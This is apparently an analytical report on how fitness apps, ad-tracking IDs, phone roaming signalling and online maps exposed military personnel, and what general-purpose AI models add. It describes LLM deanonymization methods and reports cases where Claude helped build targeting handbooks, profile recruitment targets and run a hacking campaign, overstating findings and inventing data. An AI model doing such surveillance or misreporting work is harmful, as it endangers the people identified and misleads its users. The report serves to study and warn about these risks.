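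In Britain, the i Paper found 519 people who had shared runs at sensitive military sites. Layton reports in *UK military base locations leaked through running app* that 110 of them had used Strava since January at Faslane, the base for Britain's nuclear-armed submarines, and that the reporters traced one person to a particular submarine. Others were at RAF Akrotiri in Cyprus and on Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean. Both bases had been directly involved in operations against Iran and had come under Iranian attack, according to the5krunner's *Strava Exposes 519 UK Military Personnel at Nuclear Bases* (2026).

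The Ministry of Defence replied that it did not consider fitness apps an operational threat, and that the locations of the bases were public. Faslane, for example, is on public maps, but the ministry did not address what an enemy could do with the names of the people who work there. A senior source at Northwood, the British military's central headquarters, called the data "damn good intelligence for the enemy" and warned that someone could use it to blackmail personnel or put pressure on their families.

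### Finding phones through roaming networks

A soldier who has never installed Strava, and whose phone has no advertising ID, can still be located through the phone network. When an American phone is roaming in Bahrain, its home network must keep track of which local network is serving it, or calls won't get through. Older networks exchange this information through a signalling system called SS7. Operators largely trust one another's requests, so one with legitimate access can also use the system to get a phone's rough location. Iranian operators can send such requests abroad because they have roaming agreements across the Gulf.

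The Financial Times' *US military smartphones targeted through roaming and ad tech* (July 2026) describes data from the research project Mobile Surveillance Monitor. The data showed that networks in the region had blocked waves of SS7 location requests during the build-up to the war and in its first days. Two security experts who reviewed the data thought the requests suggested a coordinated campaign. Gary Miller of Citizen Lab linked at least some of them to an Iranian mobile operator and said the senders were looking for specific devices.

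An SS7 request concerns one phone, so whoever sent these requests must already have had a list of numbers or similar identifiers, which suggests more preparation than browsing Strava. The networks blocked the requests shown in the data, so those requests did not help anyone aim a missile. Other networks may have answered similar ones, and Miller said Iran certainly had the ability to obtain continuous location information. Citizen Lab's *Bad Connection*, a study of surveillance through phone networks, found that such operations are hard to monitor or to trace to those responsible.

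This kind of tracking only partly fits the definition of inadvertent exposure. The network is designed to report where a phone is, and neither the operator nor the phone's owner intends to tell Iran. But the sender is abusing its access, and the Gulf operators were trying to block it. This tracking also differs from the "commercial location data" in Central Command's answer, which can be bought without going through a phone company.

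### Other explanations for the strikes

Iran's attacks were accurate. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel who reviewed satellite images of the damage for the Washington Post, saw no random craters that would indicate misses (*Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported*, republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer). Another reviewer, William Goodhind, thought Iran had deliberately attacked accommodation to cause mass casualties, and noted that it had also hit gyms and food halls.

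Iran didn't need to track phones to hit buildings this accurately, because buildings don't move. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told the Post that American planners had underestimated how much Iran knew about fixed sites before the war.

*How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran* (Vandermeersch, 2026), a Bellingcat investigation, found dozens of Google Maps labels for headquarters, accommodation, gyms and fuel points at four of the largest and worst-hit US bases. Iran destroyed a headquarters building and a gym at Camp Buehring in Kuwait, both of which were labelled on the map. Reviews of the gym indicated when it was busiest. Vandermeersch used a photograph published by the US military to confirm which building was the headquarters.

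If Iran used these labels, the commercial product that helped it choose targets was a map rather than a phone. But the evidence has the same weakness as the Strava evidence. When a map labels dozens of buildings on a base, an enemy who attacks the important ones will hit labelled buildings even if he has never seen the map. Experts told Vandermeersch that the labels could have informed Iran's decisions, but that Iran also had other sources of intelligence.

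The Post had earlier reported that Russia gave Iran intelligence for attacks on American forces, and Vandermeersch cites reports that this included satellite images. American defence intelligence also believed that Iran was using pictures labelled by the Chinese company MizarVision. Local people may have helped too. On 30 July Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that an online platform had shut down one of their accounts because people in Jordan, Kuwait and elsewhere had been using it to report American movements and details of bases. The Guards promised to open a new account, according to 华商网.

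Some of the Post's findings suggest, slightly, that Iran was not tracking phones closely. Commanders moved most personnel out of some bases at the start of the war, and part of the damage may have come after they left. If Iran had been tracking phones, it would presumably have fired fewer weapons at empty buildings. But it may have wanted to destroy the buildings anyway, and Cancian thought the Americans might have made some empty sites look occupied.

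The attacks on hotels are better evidence that Iran was tracking people. Iran and its allies hit several hotels in Iraq, Bahrain and elsewhere in the Gulf, injuring some American personnel and contractors. The United States had moved personnel into hotels in several countries for their safety, so Iran could not have relied entirely on a prewar target list. A US official who spoke to the Financial Times believed people linked to Iran had used commercial advertising databases to track phones in Iraqi Kurdistan. According to the newspaper, Iran is suspected of identifying hotels there that housed American government staff and contractors.

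This is the most specific public claim that Iran used advertising data in the war, but it comes from anonymous sources who described what they believed or suspected. Iran could also have found the hotels in simpler ways. A government spending database listed several contracts for the Manama hotel to provide lodging, laundry and other services to the Defense Department. Some personnel had posted hotel reviews or written about their deployments on Facebook. Hotel staff and neighbours could presumably see who was staying there.

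A month before Sky published its findings, a US official, also anonymous, told the Financial Times that any claim that data tracking "played a significant role in attacks" was "a departure from the facts". The denial doesn't contradict Central Command's answer to Congress, because Iran could have tracked phones and still chosen most of its targets in other ways. Officials have a reason to play down a threat they had known about for ten years, while the lawmakers who publicised it want stricter rules. One of them, Representative Pat Harrigan, was preparing a bill to stop technology companies from selling government employees' data. He told the newspaper he had not been briefed on any specific case of Iran using such data against American troops. L'Orient Today's *Tehran allegedly tracked US phones in the Middle East* likewise found no case of an attack directly linked to these methods.

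It would still be surprising if Iran had ignored public Strava profiles, which take almost no effort to read. Joseph Jarnecki, a researcher at RUSI, said enemies should be expected to use such data to learn about their targets. The further claim that data from the runs changed where a missile landed is harder to believe.

### How much the coincidences prove

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Iran was using Strava to choose targets, then learns that Iran hit a barracks where many Strava runs began. How much this should change that estimate depends on how likely Iran was to hit the barracks without using Strava.

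Suppose the chance of a strike on the barracks was 60 per cent if Iran was using Strava and 40 per cent if it wasn't, since a large barracks on a known base is an obvious target. In 100 imaginary wars, Iran uses Strava in 20 and hits the barracks in 12 of those. It also hits the barracks in 32 of the 80 wars in which it doesn't use Strava. Iran was therefore using Strava in 12 of the 44 wars in which it hit the barracks, or 27 per cent, so the strike raises the reader's estimate by only seven points from the original 20 per cent.

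The table gives the same calculation for two other targets. All the probabilities are invented.

| Target | Chance of a strike if Iran used Strava | Chance if it did not | Reader's estimate after a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barracks on a known base | 60% | 40% | 27% |
| Hotel with public military contracts | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Private house with no known link to the military | 40% | 1% | 91% |

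A strike on the private house would be strong evidence because it would have few other explanations. The reports describe no strike like this. The Jordan case resembles the first row, and the Bahrain case resembles the second.

Even 50 per cent is too high for the hotel, because nobody named that hotel before the attack. The reporters had more than 1,300 accounts to compare with a long list of strikes, and a match was the most interesting thing they could find. Suppose people had posted runs from 20 hotels, each with a 10 per cent chance of being hit for some other reason. Even if Iran never looked at Strava, there would be an 88 per cent chance that it hit at least one of them. If using Strava made a match certain, finding one should raise the reader's estimate that Iran used it only from 20 per cent to 22 per cent.

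A better test would be whether Iran hit hotels with public runs more often than similar hotels without them. That would require a list of all the hotels where Americans were staying, which the Pentagon has good reason not to publish.

Readers who start with a higher estimate will end with a higher one. Central Command's threat reports are a good reason to start above 20 per cent when estimating the chance that commercial location data was used in some way, but they don't mention Strava, and nobody outside the government can tell how reliable they are.

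### Videos and confiscated phones

In a letter of 28 July, the regional commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, warned that the photos and videos troops posted after attacks could show Iran, through news reports and other online posts, whether its strikes had succeeded. Iranian forces would otherwise not know whether a weapon had "missed by 50 meters" or hit a crowded building, he explained, according to a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times. American jamming and other tactics normally made it hard for Iran to find this out.

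Cooper's example was a video from the attack of 17 July in Jordan. A service member wearing Meta smart glasses had filmed the run to a bunker, and the video appeared on Instagram. It showed where people took shelter and how they got there, which could have helped Iran with its next attack, though not with choosing its target that day. Daily Wire's *Iran's Latest Weapon?* (2026) rightly treats the video as a separate problem from commercial location data, which an enemy could use before attacking.

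Taking away phones would help with both. In *US military may require some troops in Mideast to surrender cell phones*, published on 29 July, Stewart (2026) cited two sources who said that some troops in Jordan already expected to lose their phones within days, and a third who said only that the military was considering taking them. A Central Command spokesman called Cooper's letter "a general reminder", and a defence official would not tell Fox News whether the military had ordered anyone to hand in a phone. In December it was still unclear whether commanders had taken phones away.

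Confiscating phones would also protect against tracking through roaming networks, which privacy settings cannot prevent while a phone is connected. But many troops use their phones to tell their families that they are safe, and some relatives were already anxious about Iranian claims of deadly strikes. Commanders would also have to collect smartwatches and smart glasses. The French officer on the carrier had recorded his run with a watch, according to 华商网.

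### Disabling the advertising IDs

The armed services told Wyden during the summer that they had disabled advertising IDs on government devices. The Office of Senator Wyden (2026) released their letters on 4 September. The Army separately told Reuters when it had done so, and The Straits Times carried the Reuters report as *US military turns off ad trackers on devices* (2026).

| Service | Devices | When it disabled the IDs |
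|---|---|---|
| Army | Windows computers | Before 2021 |
| Army | Apple and Android mobile devices | By February 2026 |
| Air Force | Windows and Android devices | 23–27 July 2026 |
| Air Force | iPhones and iPads | No separate date given |
| Navy and Marine Corps | Government devices | No date given; done by 22 July 2026 |
| Special Operations Command | Mobile devices | No date given; done by 28 July 2026 |
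| Special Operations Command | Windows computers | "Recently", as of 28 July 2026 |

The National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency both recommended the measure. The Air Force started applying it to its Windows and Android devices after Congress had asked about them, and finished in five days, so technical difficulty doesn't seem to explain the delay.

The Army's date is hard to reconcile with Central Command's answer in April that some phones in the region still had the setting on. Both could be true if different organisations managed the phones. According to the Financial Times, a review that the Pentagon's inspector general began in 2024 had also found that the military had not fixed this problem on the phones it issued.

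Zach Edwards, a co-founder of the advertising privacy company Decryptads, told Reuters that disabling the IDs was "definitely a positive thing" and would keep the devices' locations out of many bulk sales. He warned that someone could still track a device in more complicated ways, by combining its technical details with information about its network or location.

None of these changes applied to phones that troops and contractors had bought themselves. Michael Stokes, a former CIA official whose company sells secure communications, told the Financial Times that government employees often set aside their secure phones or carry personal phones as well. Someone who carries both can still be tracked through the personal phone. In their May letter, the lawmakers had asked the Pentagon to require personnel to disable the advertising ID on any personal phone they took to a military facility or on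 an overseas deployment. They also wanted it to replace Google's Chrome browser on unclassified government devices with browsers that block tracking.

### The request for an inspector general's review

Location data from military facilities was still on sale in September, according to Wyden and Harrigan. They wrote to the inspector general with three possible reasons. Some parts of the military might not have fully disabled the IDs, or might have done so only recently. Brokers might be able to recognise a phone without its ID. Or all the remaining data might come from personal phones.

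These explanations call for different remedies. If the records come from government phones, the services need to check those phones' settings. If brokers can do without the ID, disabling it on every phone in the military would not be enough. If the records come from personal phones, the Pentagon would have to regulate devices it doesn't own or keep them out of sensitive areas. The inspector general could begin to test these explanations by searching data the government had already bought for records from bases and checking whether they came from government phones.

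In June, the inspectors general of the Pentagon and two other agencies had announced a broad review of the war (Brest, 2026, *Pentagon inspector general leading oversight of Iran war*). Wyden and Harrigan wanted an examination specifically of location data, and asked the inspector general to say by 2 October what the office would do. No reply appears to have become public by early December.

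## 2023–2026: What general-purpose AI models add

Journalists and analysts did most of the work of connecting Strava profiles, brokers' files and online maps with military secrets. General-purpose AI models, which can read text and images and do many other kinds of task on request, can now do much of this work. They can also act as agents, working through a job in many steps with tools such as a web browser. These models can help someone work out a secret from public data, and they can also expose their own users, because whatever someone types into an online chatbot reaches the company that runs it.

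### Identifying people from what they write

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer where people lived, what jobs they had and how much they earned from their online posts. A later system, AutoProfiler, extracted such facts from pseudonymous accounts with 85 to 92 per cent accuracy, but its developers still had to search LinkedIn by hand for the people behind the accounts.

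In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) automated that last step. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarised what each user had written, and the team removed names, links and other direct identifiers. They then gave each summary to an agent that could search the web and asked it to identify the person. The agent named 226 people (67 per cent) correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the rest.

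Each search cost $1 to $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct name. The researchers think a human investigator could have needed hours for the same job.

People who link an account to their real name probably aren't trying very hard to hide, so they are easier to identify than most. For a more realistic test, the team used partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about how they used AI, published by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. The agent tried to identify 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and named 11. The researchers judged nine of the names to be right but could not be certain.

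To compare models with older methods, the team started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. One model summarised each person's writing. Software converted the summaries into lists of numbers and used them to find the 100 accounts most similar to each profile. A second model chose the most likely match or rejected them all, and a third checked the choice and gave a confidence rating.

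The older method once identified Netflix customers by comparing their film ratings with public reviews. The researchers adapted it to compare people on a fixed list of 332 attributes, such as cities, employers and programming languages. The table shows how many of the 987 people each method found when set to be right 90 or 99 per cent of the time.

| Method | Found when 90% of matches are right | Found when 99% are right |
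|---|---|---|
| Older method with fixed attributes | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Similarity of summaries alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Similarity, then models that compare the candidates | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At the stricter setting, the full method found about 445 people and made four or five mistakes, while the older method found one person. A fixed list misses most mentions of people's work and home town because people bring these up in passing and in many different ways.

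In another experiment, the researchers split each of 5,000 Reddit users' comments into two sets, at least a year apart, and treated the sets as separate accounts. Their best method reconnected a third of the users, and 99 per cent of the matches it made were correct. A soldier who replaces an account after a security briefing may therefore still be recognisable if someone has kept a copy of the old one.

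These experiments were easier than a real search in one respect, because every person searched for had a true match. Someone looking for intelligence officers would search for many people who have no second account, and each of those searches could produce a false match. The researchers estimated that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, a version of their method would find 9 per cent of the true matches, and 90 per cent of the matches it reported would be correct.

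That estimate goes beyond what the researchers' test could measure. In a search for 10 million people, 1,000 would have a match and the method would find 90 of them. For 90 per cent of its reported matches to be correct, it could wrongly match only ten of the other nearly 10 million people, or about one in a million. The test included 5,000 accounts with no match, far too few to detect such a rare error.

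The researchers tested the method on programmers, scientists and Reddit users, not on military personnel. Soldiers may write less about their work than programmers do, but many list their military postings on LinkedIn, and the same method could match those profiles to pseudonymous accounts where they complain about the barracks.

### Locating photographs

In 2012 the US Army warned soldiers about the location coordinates that phones save in photo files. Even without these coordinates, an AI model can often use the plants, road markings and buildings in a photo to work out where it was taken.

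*GeoAgent* (2026) tested models that could move around a scene before guessing where they were. The best, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, made half its guesses within 5 km of the right place and named the right city about half the time. Humans had a median error of 996 km and named the right city 7 per cent of the time. But Gemini's mean error was more than 900 km, so some of its guesses must have been thousands of kilometres out. Anyone using it to find a soldier would need a way to tell the good guesses from the bad ones.

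*GeoGuesser Bench* (2026), published in November, compared 23 models with expert players on rounds from a location-guessing competition, and none matched the experts. The experts averaged 4,770 points, against 4,352 for Claude Opus 4.8. The human score was slightly inflated because it used the better of two players' guesses in each round. Anthropic also already had a stronger model than Opus 4.8. The four best models averaged about three moves or fewer per round, so they might do nearly as well with a single photograph.

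The results depend heavily on which pictures are used. *Not Where You Think* (2026) used 525 ordinary outdoor photographs and left out the ones that looked like landmarks, because a system can recognise a famous landmark without being good at locating ordinary scenes. *Where or Who?* (2026) found that the ranking of systems can reverse when the same photographers took both the test pictures and the reference pictures.

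None of these tests was designed to find soldiers or bases. A base may be harder to locate from a picture than a town because there are fewer pictures of it online. But an enemy who already has a list of bases only has to decide which one a picture shows, which is much easier than searching the whole world.

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes evaluations closer to military use, including using fragments of information to locate people. On some military and intelligence tasks, models could do what only a few highly trained experts had been able to do before. The tasks were simulated, so the results don't measure how often people use models this way.

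### What becomes cheaper

Investigating 50,000 people, roughly the number of American troops in the Middle East in April, would cost between $50,000 and $200,000 at one to four dollars a search. Many of the searches would find nothing, but at that price a foreign intelligence service would not have to choose in advance which soldiers to investigate. By comparison, an American special operations command paid Anomaly Six $589,500 in 2020 to try out a single feed of phone locations.

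Models also make it easier to combine sources that no single company holds. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on accounts the company banned between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a user linked to Iran who was preparing targeting recommendations against American naval forces. With Claude's help, the user built software to compile "targeting handbooks" from public data. The handbooks included a list of American personnel taken from the captions of published military photographs. The user also collected identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast, scripts for searching commercial satellite images, and a list of websites that revealed naval movements.

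This is the kind of aggregation that worried the Purple Dragon team in Vietnam. It is also the most direct public evidence that someone linked to Iran used a general-purpose model to study American forces. Anthropic reported no attack based on the handbooks. An Iranian analyst could have copied names from photo captions by hand, so the model probably helped mainly by saving time.

Language used to limit this work too. Another user, whom Anthropic connected to the Chinese government, wanted information about Uyghur units in the new Syrian army but could not speak Arabic. Claude sorted messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and helped identify people who might be open to recruitment because they were short of money or separated from their families. It then drafted messages in Syrian dialect to possible informants and translated their replies as they arrived. It refused several requests,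 including one for help with covert interrogation. Anthropic thought the user was probably a contractor for Chinese state security, but had low confidence in this.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that AI was making state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target (The Next Web, *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, 2026). Both of these cases are consistent with his claim, since Iran had reasons to study American ships before it had Claude, and China was already interested in Uyghur fighters.

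A model still needs information about a person to identify them. In one of Lermen and colleagues' experiments, the only clues were the films that people had discussed in different parts of Reddit. When the method was set so that 90 per cent of its matches were correct, it identified 3 per cent of the people who had mentioned one film in both places, and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. A model would have very little information about a sailor with no public accounts, unless his name is in a photo caption or someone has bought his phone's location history.

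Models also make things up. When hackers used Claude to break into computer systems in 2025, it often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented data, so they had to check its results. An analyst who used a model to identify intelligence officers would also have to verify its answers.

### Whether to keep personal data out of commercial models

Some researchers warned about the military use of these models before any of the 2026 cases became public. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024), a paper for the AI Now Institute, argues that the debate about AI and weapons had concentrated on narrow, hypothetical dangers. Armed forces were already using AI for intelligence, surveillance and finding targets, and the paper treats these uses as evidence that the danger is real.

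The paper argues that nobody has a reliable way to stop personal information in commercial models from contributing to this kind of work. Because the models are widely available, adversaries can use them too. An army that builds its own systems on a commercial model also gives attackers new ways into those systems. The paper concludes that both personal data and military AI systems may need to be kept separate from commercial models.

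The Iranian handbooks support the prediction that adversaries would use commercial models to find targets, but they are weaker support for the remedy. The names came from captions that the user had collected from the web, so the user did not need a model that had learned them in training. The agent that identified Hacker News users also searched the web. Lermen and colleagues could not rule out that their models had memorized some of the posts, but the models did much better when allowed to reason for longer, which memorization alone would not explain.

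Removing personal data from training would therefore probably not have prevented either case. It might still make models worse at interpreting such data, since they presumably learn how people describe their lives by reading many such descriptions. To test this, researchers would need to train two otherwise similar models, one with the personal data and one without, and have both try to identify the same people.

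Some capable models are also already free to download, and a new rule for commercial models would not affect copies that a foreign government runs on its own computers. These objections matter less to the case for keeping military systems separate, because an army can decide what to build its own systems on, whatever its adversaries do.

### Secrets typed into chatbots

When someone gives a chatbot a report to improve, the company that runs the chatbot can usually store and examine the text. Unlike a public run on Strava, the text isn't visible to strangers, but the company's investigators may see it.

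In the summer of 2025 Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uploaded contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT. CISA defends the American government's civilian networks. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* reports that the documents were marked "for official use only" but not classified. The uploads set off security alerts and led to a review by the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. Politico reported the uploads in January 2026, and Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Gottumukkala about them.

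The department barred most of its employees from using ChatGPT, but CISA said its director had permission and that his use was "short-term and limited" (MeriTalk's *CISA Confirms Acting Director Used ChatGPT Under Short-Term Exception*). He last used it in mid-July 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal*.

There is no public evidence that the documents went any further than OpenAI, the American company that runs ChatGPT, so the proven harm is small. The government knew about the uploads because its own systems flagged them. If an official had typed the same text into a personal phone, those systems would probably not have detected it.

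OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, published in February 2026, describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who revealed much more by asking ChatGPT to polish status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". These were secret campaigns to silence the Chinese government's critics and discredit foreign politicians.

In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to edit a progress report, which showed that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

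The report mentioned a hashtag, a Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI searched for it and found it on a few social media sites from late October, next to cartoons attacking Takaichi. This is much better evidence than the overlap between Strava runs and Iranian missile strikes, because hardly anyone else would have had a reason to use that phrase.

OpenAI could not check much of the rest. The user wrote that 300 people in one province worked on such operations, and that officers had posed as American immigration officials to frighten a dissident. An official reporting to superiors has a reason to exaggerate, but the reports also contained unflattering figures. Of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, fewer than 150 had received over 300 shares or comments. Ben Nimmo, who leads investigations at OpenAI, told reporters that the operation had "revealed a lot about China's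 strategy", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

Like the contractor who logged runs in the Middle East, the user made the mistake of using a convenient product for an ordinary chore. ChatGPT worked as designed, and the user unintentionally told an American company about the campaigns. Within months, members of another covert operation had ChatGPT edit their work reports, including their concerns about operational security, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026).

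### Hacking and weapons work seen through accounts

An agent's logs can reveal more than a chatbot's because the agent carries out the operation itself. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a hacking campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers had Claude attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that a few of the attacks succeeded.

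Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the practical work, and people mainly chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Claude also kept notes on what it had found and stolen so other operators could take over.

Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign and warned the victims. It could see the attackers working on many targets at once, whereas a hacked organisation normally sees only the attack on its own network. Anthropic could not see what the attackers did without Claude, including what other teams did with the access they were apparently given. The hackers created the evidence themselves by using the product, but the exposure was only partly inadvertent, because Anthropic was looking for misuse and meant to stop it.

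Anthropic's September 2026 report describes weapons programmes that came to light in the same way. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. Within hours of a failed test launch, the group asked Claude what had gone wrong, so Anthropic learned about both the test and its result. A user in China designing software to plan attacks on air defences changed its default scenario partway through the project to 12 targets in Taiwan. That change would interest an intelligence agency, but it doesn't prove that China was planning an attack, because a military researcher might choose Taiwan for an exercise.

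People who avoided American services could still expose their work to an American company. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. One customer, whom Anthropic considered likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military sites.

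Anthropic says another Chinese company, DeepSeek, did the same with requests from someone handling data for a Russian defence agency. It says those requests contained working login details for a government database. The two customers had no reason to expect that Anthropic would see their requests. Anthropic accuses both companies of copying its technology, so it has an interest in making them look bad. The published evidence for these two cases is Anthropic's own account of its logs.

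Nearly everything the public knows about such exposures comes from American companies writing about the agents of US rivals and adversaries. A Chinese company whose chatbot was popular with Western officials could learn just as much about them. It would have little reason to publish its findings, and might give them to the Chinese government instead.

An operation can avoid this kind of exposure by running a model on its own computers. The Chinese police user's reports mentioned doing this with DeepSeek and Qwen, two models that anyone can download. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic had seen the design and could ban the consultant's account, but the finished system used local models, so Anthropic could not see whom the intelligence service looked up or switch the system off.

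## Why a decade of warnings led to so little protection

In 2016 a contractor showed American special forces that advertising data could reveal their movements. Special Operations Command did not confirm until July 2026 that it had disabled the advertising IDs on its mobile devices.

Other institutions were slow too. The FBI dates in the table below come from the Justice Department inspector general's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025). The 2017 warning to the Pentagon appears in *Information Environment* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Senators Wyden and Schmitt wrote the warning about phone contracts.

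| Institution | Early warning | First broad response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US special operations forces | 2016: a contractor follows their phones to Syria | By July 2026: advertising IDs off on government mobile devices | Up to 10 years |
| Pentagon, connected devices | 2017: GAO reports security risks and gaps in policy | August 2018: order restricting location features | About 1 year |
| FBI | 2018: a drug cartel's hacker tracks an FBI official | January 2023: review covering the whole bureau | 4 to 5 years |
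| Congress | January 2021: the Defense Intelligence Agency admits buying phone locations | April 2024: ban on sales to four countries | 3 years |
| Pentagon, phone contracts | December 2024: letter from two senators | None complete by October 2026 | Nearly 2 years so far |

The length of the delay between a warning and the response depends on what counts as a response. The FBI had set up working groups before 2023, and turning off advertising IDs on government phones did not protect the personal phones that special forces also carry. The quickest response followed the Strava heatmap, which embarrassed the Pentagon in public, whereas the 2016 briefing stayed secret for five years. This suggests that publicity sped up the response, though five cases are too few to be sure.

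The FBI's early warning was the most serious. According to the inspector general, someone connected to the "El Chapo" drug cartel told the bureau in 2018 that the cartel had hired a hacker to watch the US embassy in Mexico City. The hacker picked out an FBI official, used the official's phone number to get call records and locations, and followed the official through the city's cameras. The case agent said the cartel used the information to intimidate and, in some instances, kill potential witnesses and sources. Because the cartel hired a hacker, the case is a poor example of inadvertent exposure, but it showed the FBI what an enemy might do with a phone's location.

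The five common explanations for the lack of protection are careless people, unsafe default settings, privacy reviews that consider one user at a time, agencies that buy the data themselves, and weak laws. Each fits some of the cases, but none explains why the government took so long to protect phones and computers that it owned.

### Careless individuals

Armed forces often blame the person who posted a run or a photograph, and sometimes they are right. Soldiers chose to type nuclear security details into study flashcards, and the French officer who posted a run around an aircraft carrier broke existing guidelines.

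The phone data from German bases is different because the people there had only used ordinary apps. *The Pentagon Knew Enemies Could Track Troops' Phones for Years* reports that when Wired asked about the data, a Pentagon spokesperson urged service members to remember their training. Training might persuade a soldier to delete a weather app, but he still won't know which of thousands of other apps pass on his location. Training also doesn't help an officer who appears in a cousin's wedding photographs.

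Sometimes the military itself published identifying details. A military public affairs office issued a press release that named and pictured a service member who had completed urban sniper training. GAO's investigators used it to find the sniper's date of birth and photographs of the sniper's family.

Carelessness also doesn't explain the long delay well. Some people in any large force will ignore advice, and commanders who learned this from Strava in 2018 could have planned for it afterwards. *Death by a Thousand Cuts*, a 2023 report from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, recommended steps the Army could take as an organisation under its existing powers, and put these ahead of individual training and new national laws.

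### Unsafe defaults

Default settings explain much of the exposure from fitness apps. Strava's heatmap included everyone who had not opted out, and Polar made new accounts private but left the settings on old ones unchanged. Defaults matter little for face search engines or satellite pictures, because the people shown in them never had a setting to change.

Commercial trackers were also common on the Army's own networks. *Tracking The Trackers* (Master, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Army Cyber Institute, examined the 1,000 internet addresses that users of the Army's unclassified networks in the continental United States requested most often in February and March 2024. It checked each one against a public database of commercial trackers. When someone visits a website, code in the page often reports the visit to another company, at an address that exists only to receive such data.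 The study found 212 of these addresses in the top 1,000, and another 104 that were ordinary websites with tracking code in them.

Of the 212 trackers, 57 were for advertising. Adobe, which also sells software to the military, ran more of them than any other company. One belonged to TikTok, although a law signed in December 2022 had banned its app from government devices. Another belonged to Criteo, a French advertising company that specialises in recognising the same person across devices. The researchers thought Criteo might be able to link a soldier's work computer to their personal phone.

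The Army already had a system that could strip out tracking code before a page reached the user, but all 1,000 addresses were on a list of exceptions that bypassed it. Master and colleagues concluded that the Army could fix most of this by changing settings, with little money and no new legal authority.

The count doesn't show what data left the network, and other defences further along might have blocked some of the trackers. It also treats a rarely used address the same as a busy one, and a second set of data suggests that this understated the problem. *The U.S. Army can't escape the internet's surveillance machine* (2026) reports that trackers in that set were about 19 per cent of the top addresses but received nearly 42 per cent of the requests.

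An unsafe default can explain why a soldier's new phone leaks data, but it is a much weaker excuse for an organisation that employs administrators to choose its computer settings.

### Reviews that consider one user at a time

Companies rarely publish their privacy reviews, so most of the evidence that these reviews overlook risks to groups comes from the finished products and how companies defended them. Strava defended its heatmap only in terms of the individual runner, and the privacy notices in weather apps are also written for the individual user.

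The Pentagon reviewed apps on its own phones in much the same way. Its inspector general's *Management Advisory* (DoD OIG, 2023) describes a service that managed about 140,000 military phones and tablets. At least 26 of the department's 46 components used the service, which gave their staff unrestricted access to public app stores. Auditors found games, dating apps and shopping apps on one component's devices. Many of the apps, including some for weather and fitness, requested access to the camera, microphone or GPS.

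The department's policy required each phone to keep personal apps away from official documents and each user to sign an agreement saying they had received training. If both conditions were met, nobody had to assess the app itself. But separating apps from documents did nothing to protect the phone's location. The service also ran a store of apps for personal use, which warned that apps might monitor the GPS and disclose sensitive locations. Each user could decide whether to accept that risk, even though it could affect everyone on their base.

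This explanation works best for anonymous data about places. It works badly for Polar's maps of soldiers' homes and for the presidents' bodyguards, where better protection of each individual would have solved most of the problem. Reviews also do not inevitably overlook groups. Google switched off live traffic for all of Ukraine within days, and the Justice Department's 2025 rule protects even a single location record from a listed government site.

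### Agencies that buy the data

If agencies are reluctant to give up a source of intelligence, they would probably be slowest to adopt protections that would also shield their targets. Some of the record fits this explanation. The 2016 briefing stayed secret while the military bought more data, and the FTC's order against Gravy Analytics made an exception for national security. Sherman (2026) argues in *Iran War Shows Adversaries Can Exploit Big Data, Too* that gaps left in privacy laws for national security reasons can backfire. He thinks some officials saw only how the data could help American missions.

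The government's purchases of commercial data may help explain why it was slow to warn the public and regulate brokers, but they don't explain why it neglected its own equipment. American analysts would have lost almost nothing if the military had turned off the advertising IDs on its own phones, because they wanted to follow militants and foreign soldiers, whose phones would have kept producing records. The trackers on Army computers are even harder to explain by these purchases.

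### Laws that leave the trade open

Weak law best explains why Duke's researchers could buy the lists, since no commander had the power to stop brokers from selling them. But the European cases suggest that stricter law may not be enough. EU privacy law appears to forbid most of the trade, yet reporters obtained data on the movements of EU staff in Brussels for free. Law is also largely irrelevant to the Strava case, because users published their runs themselves.

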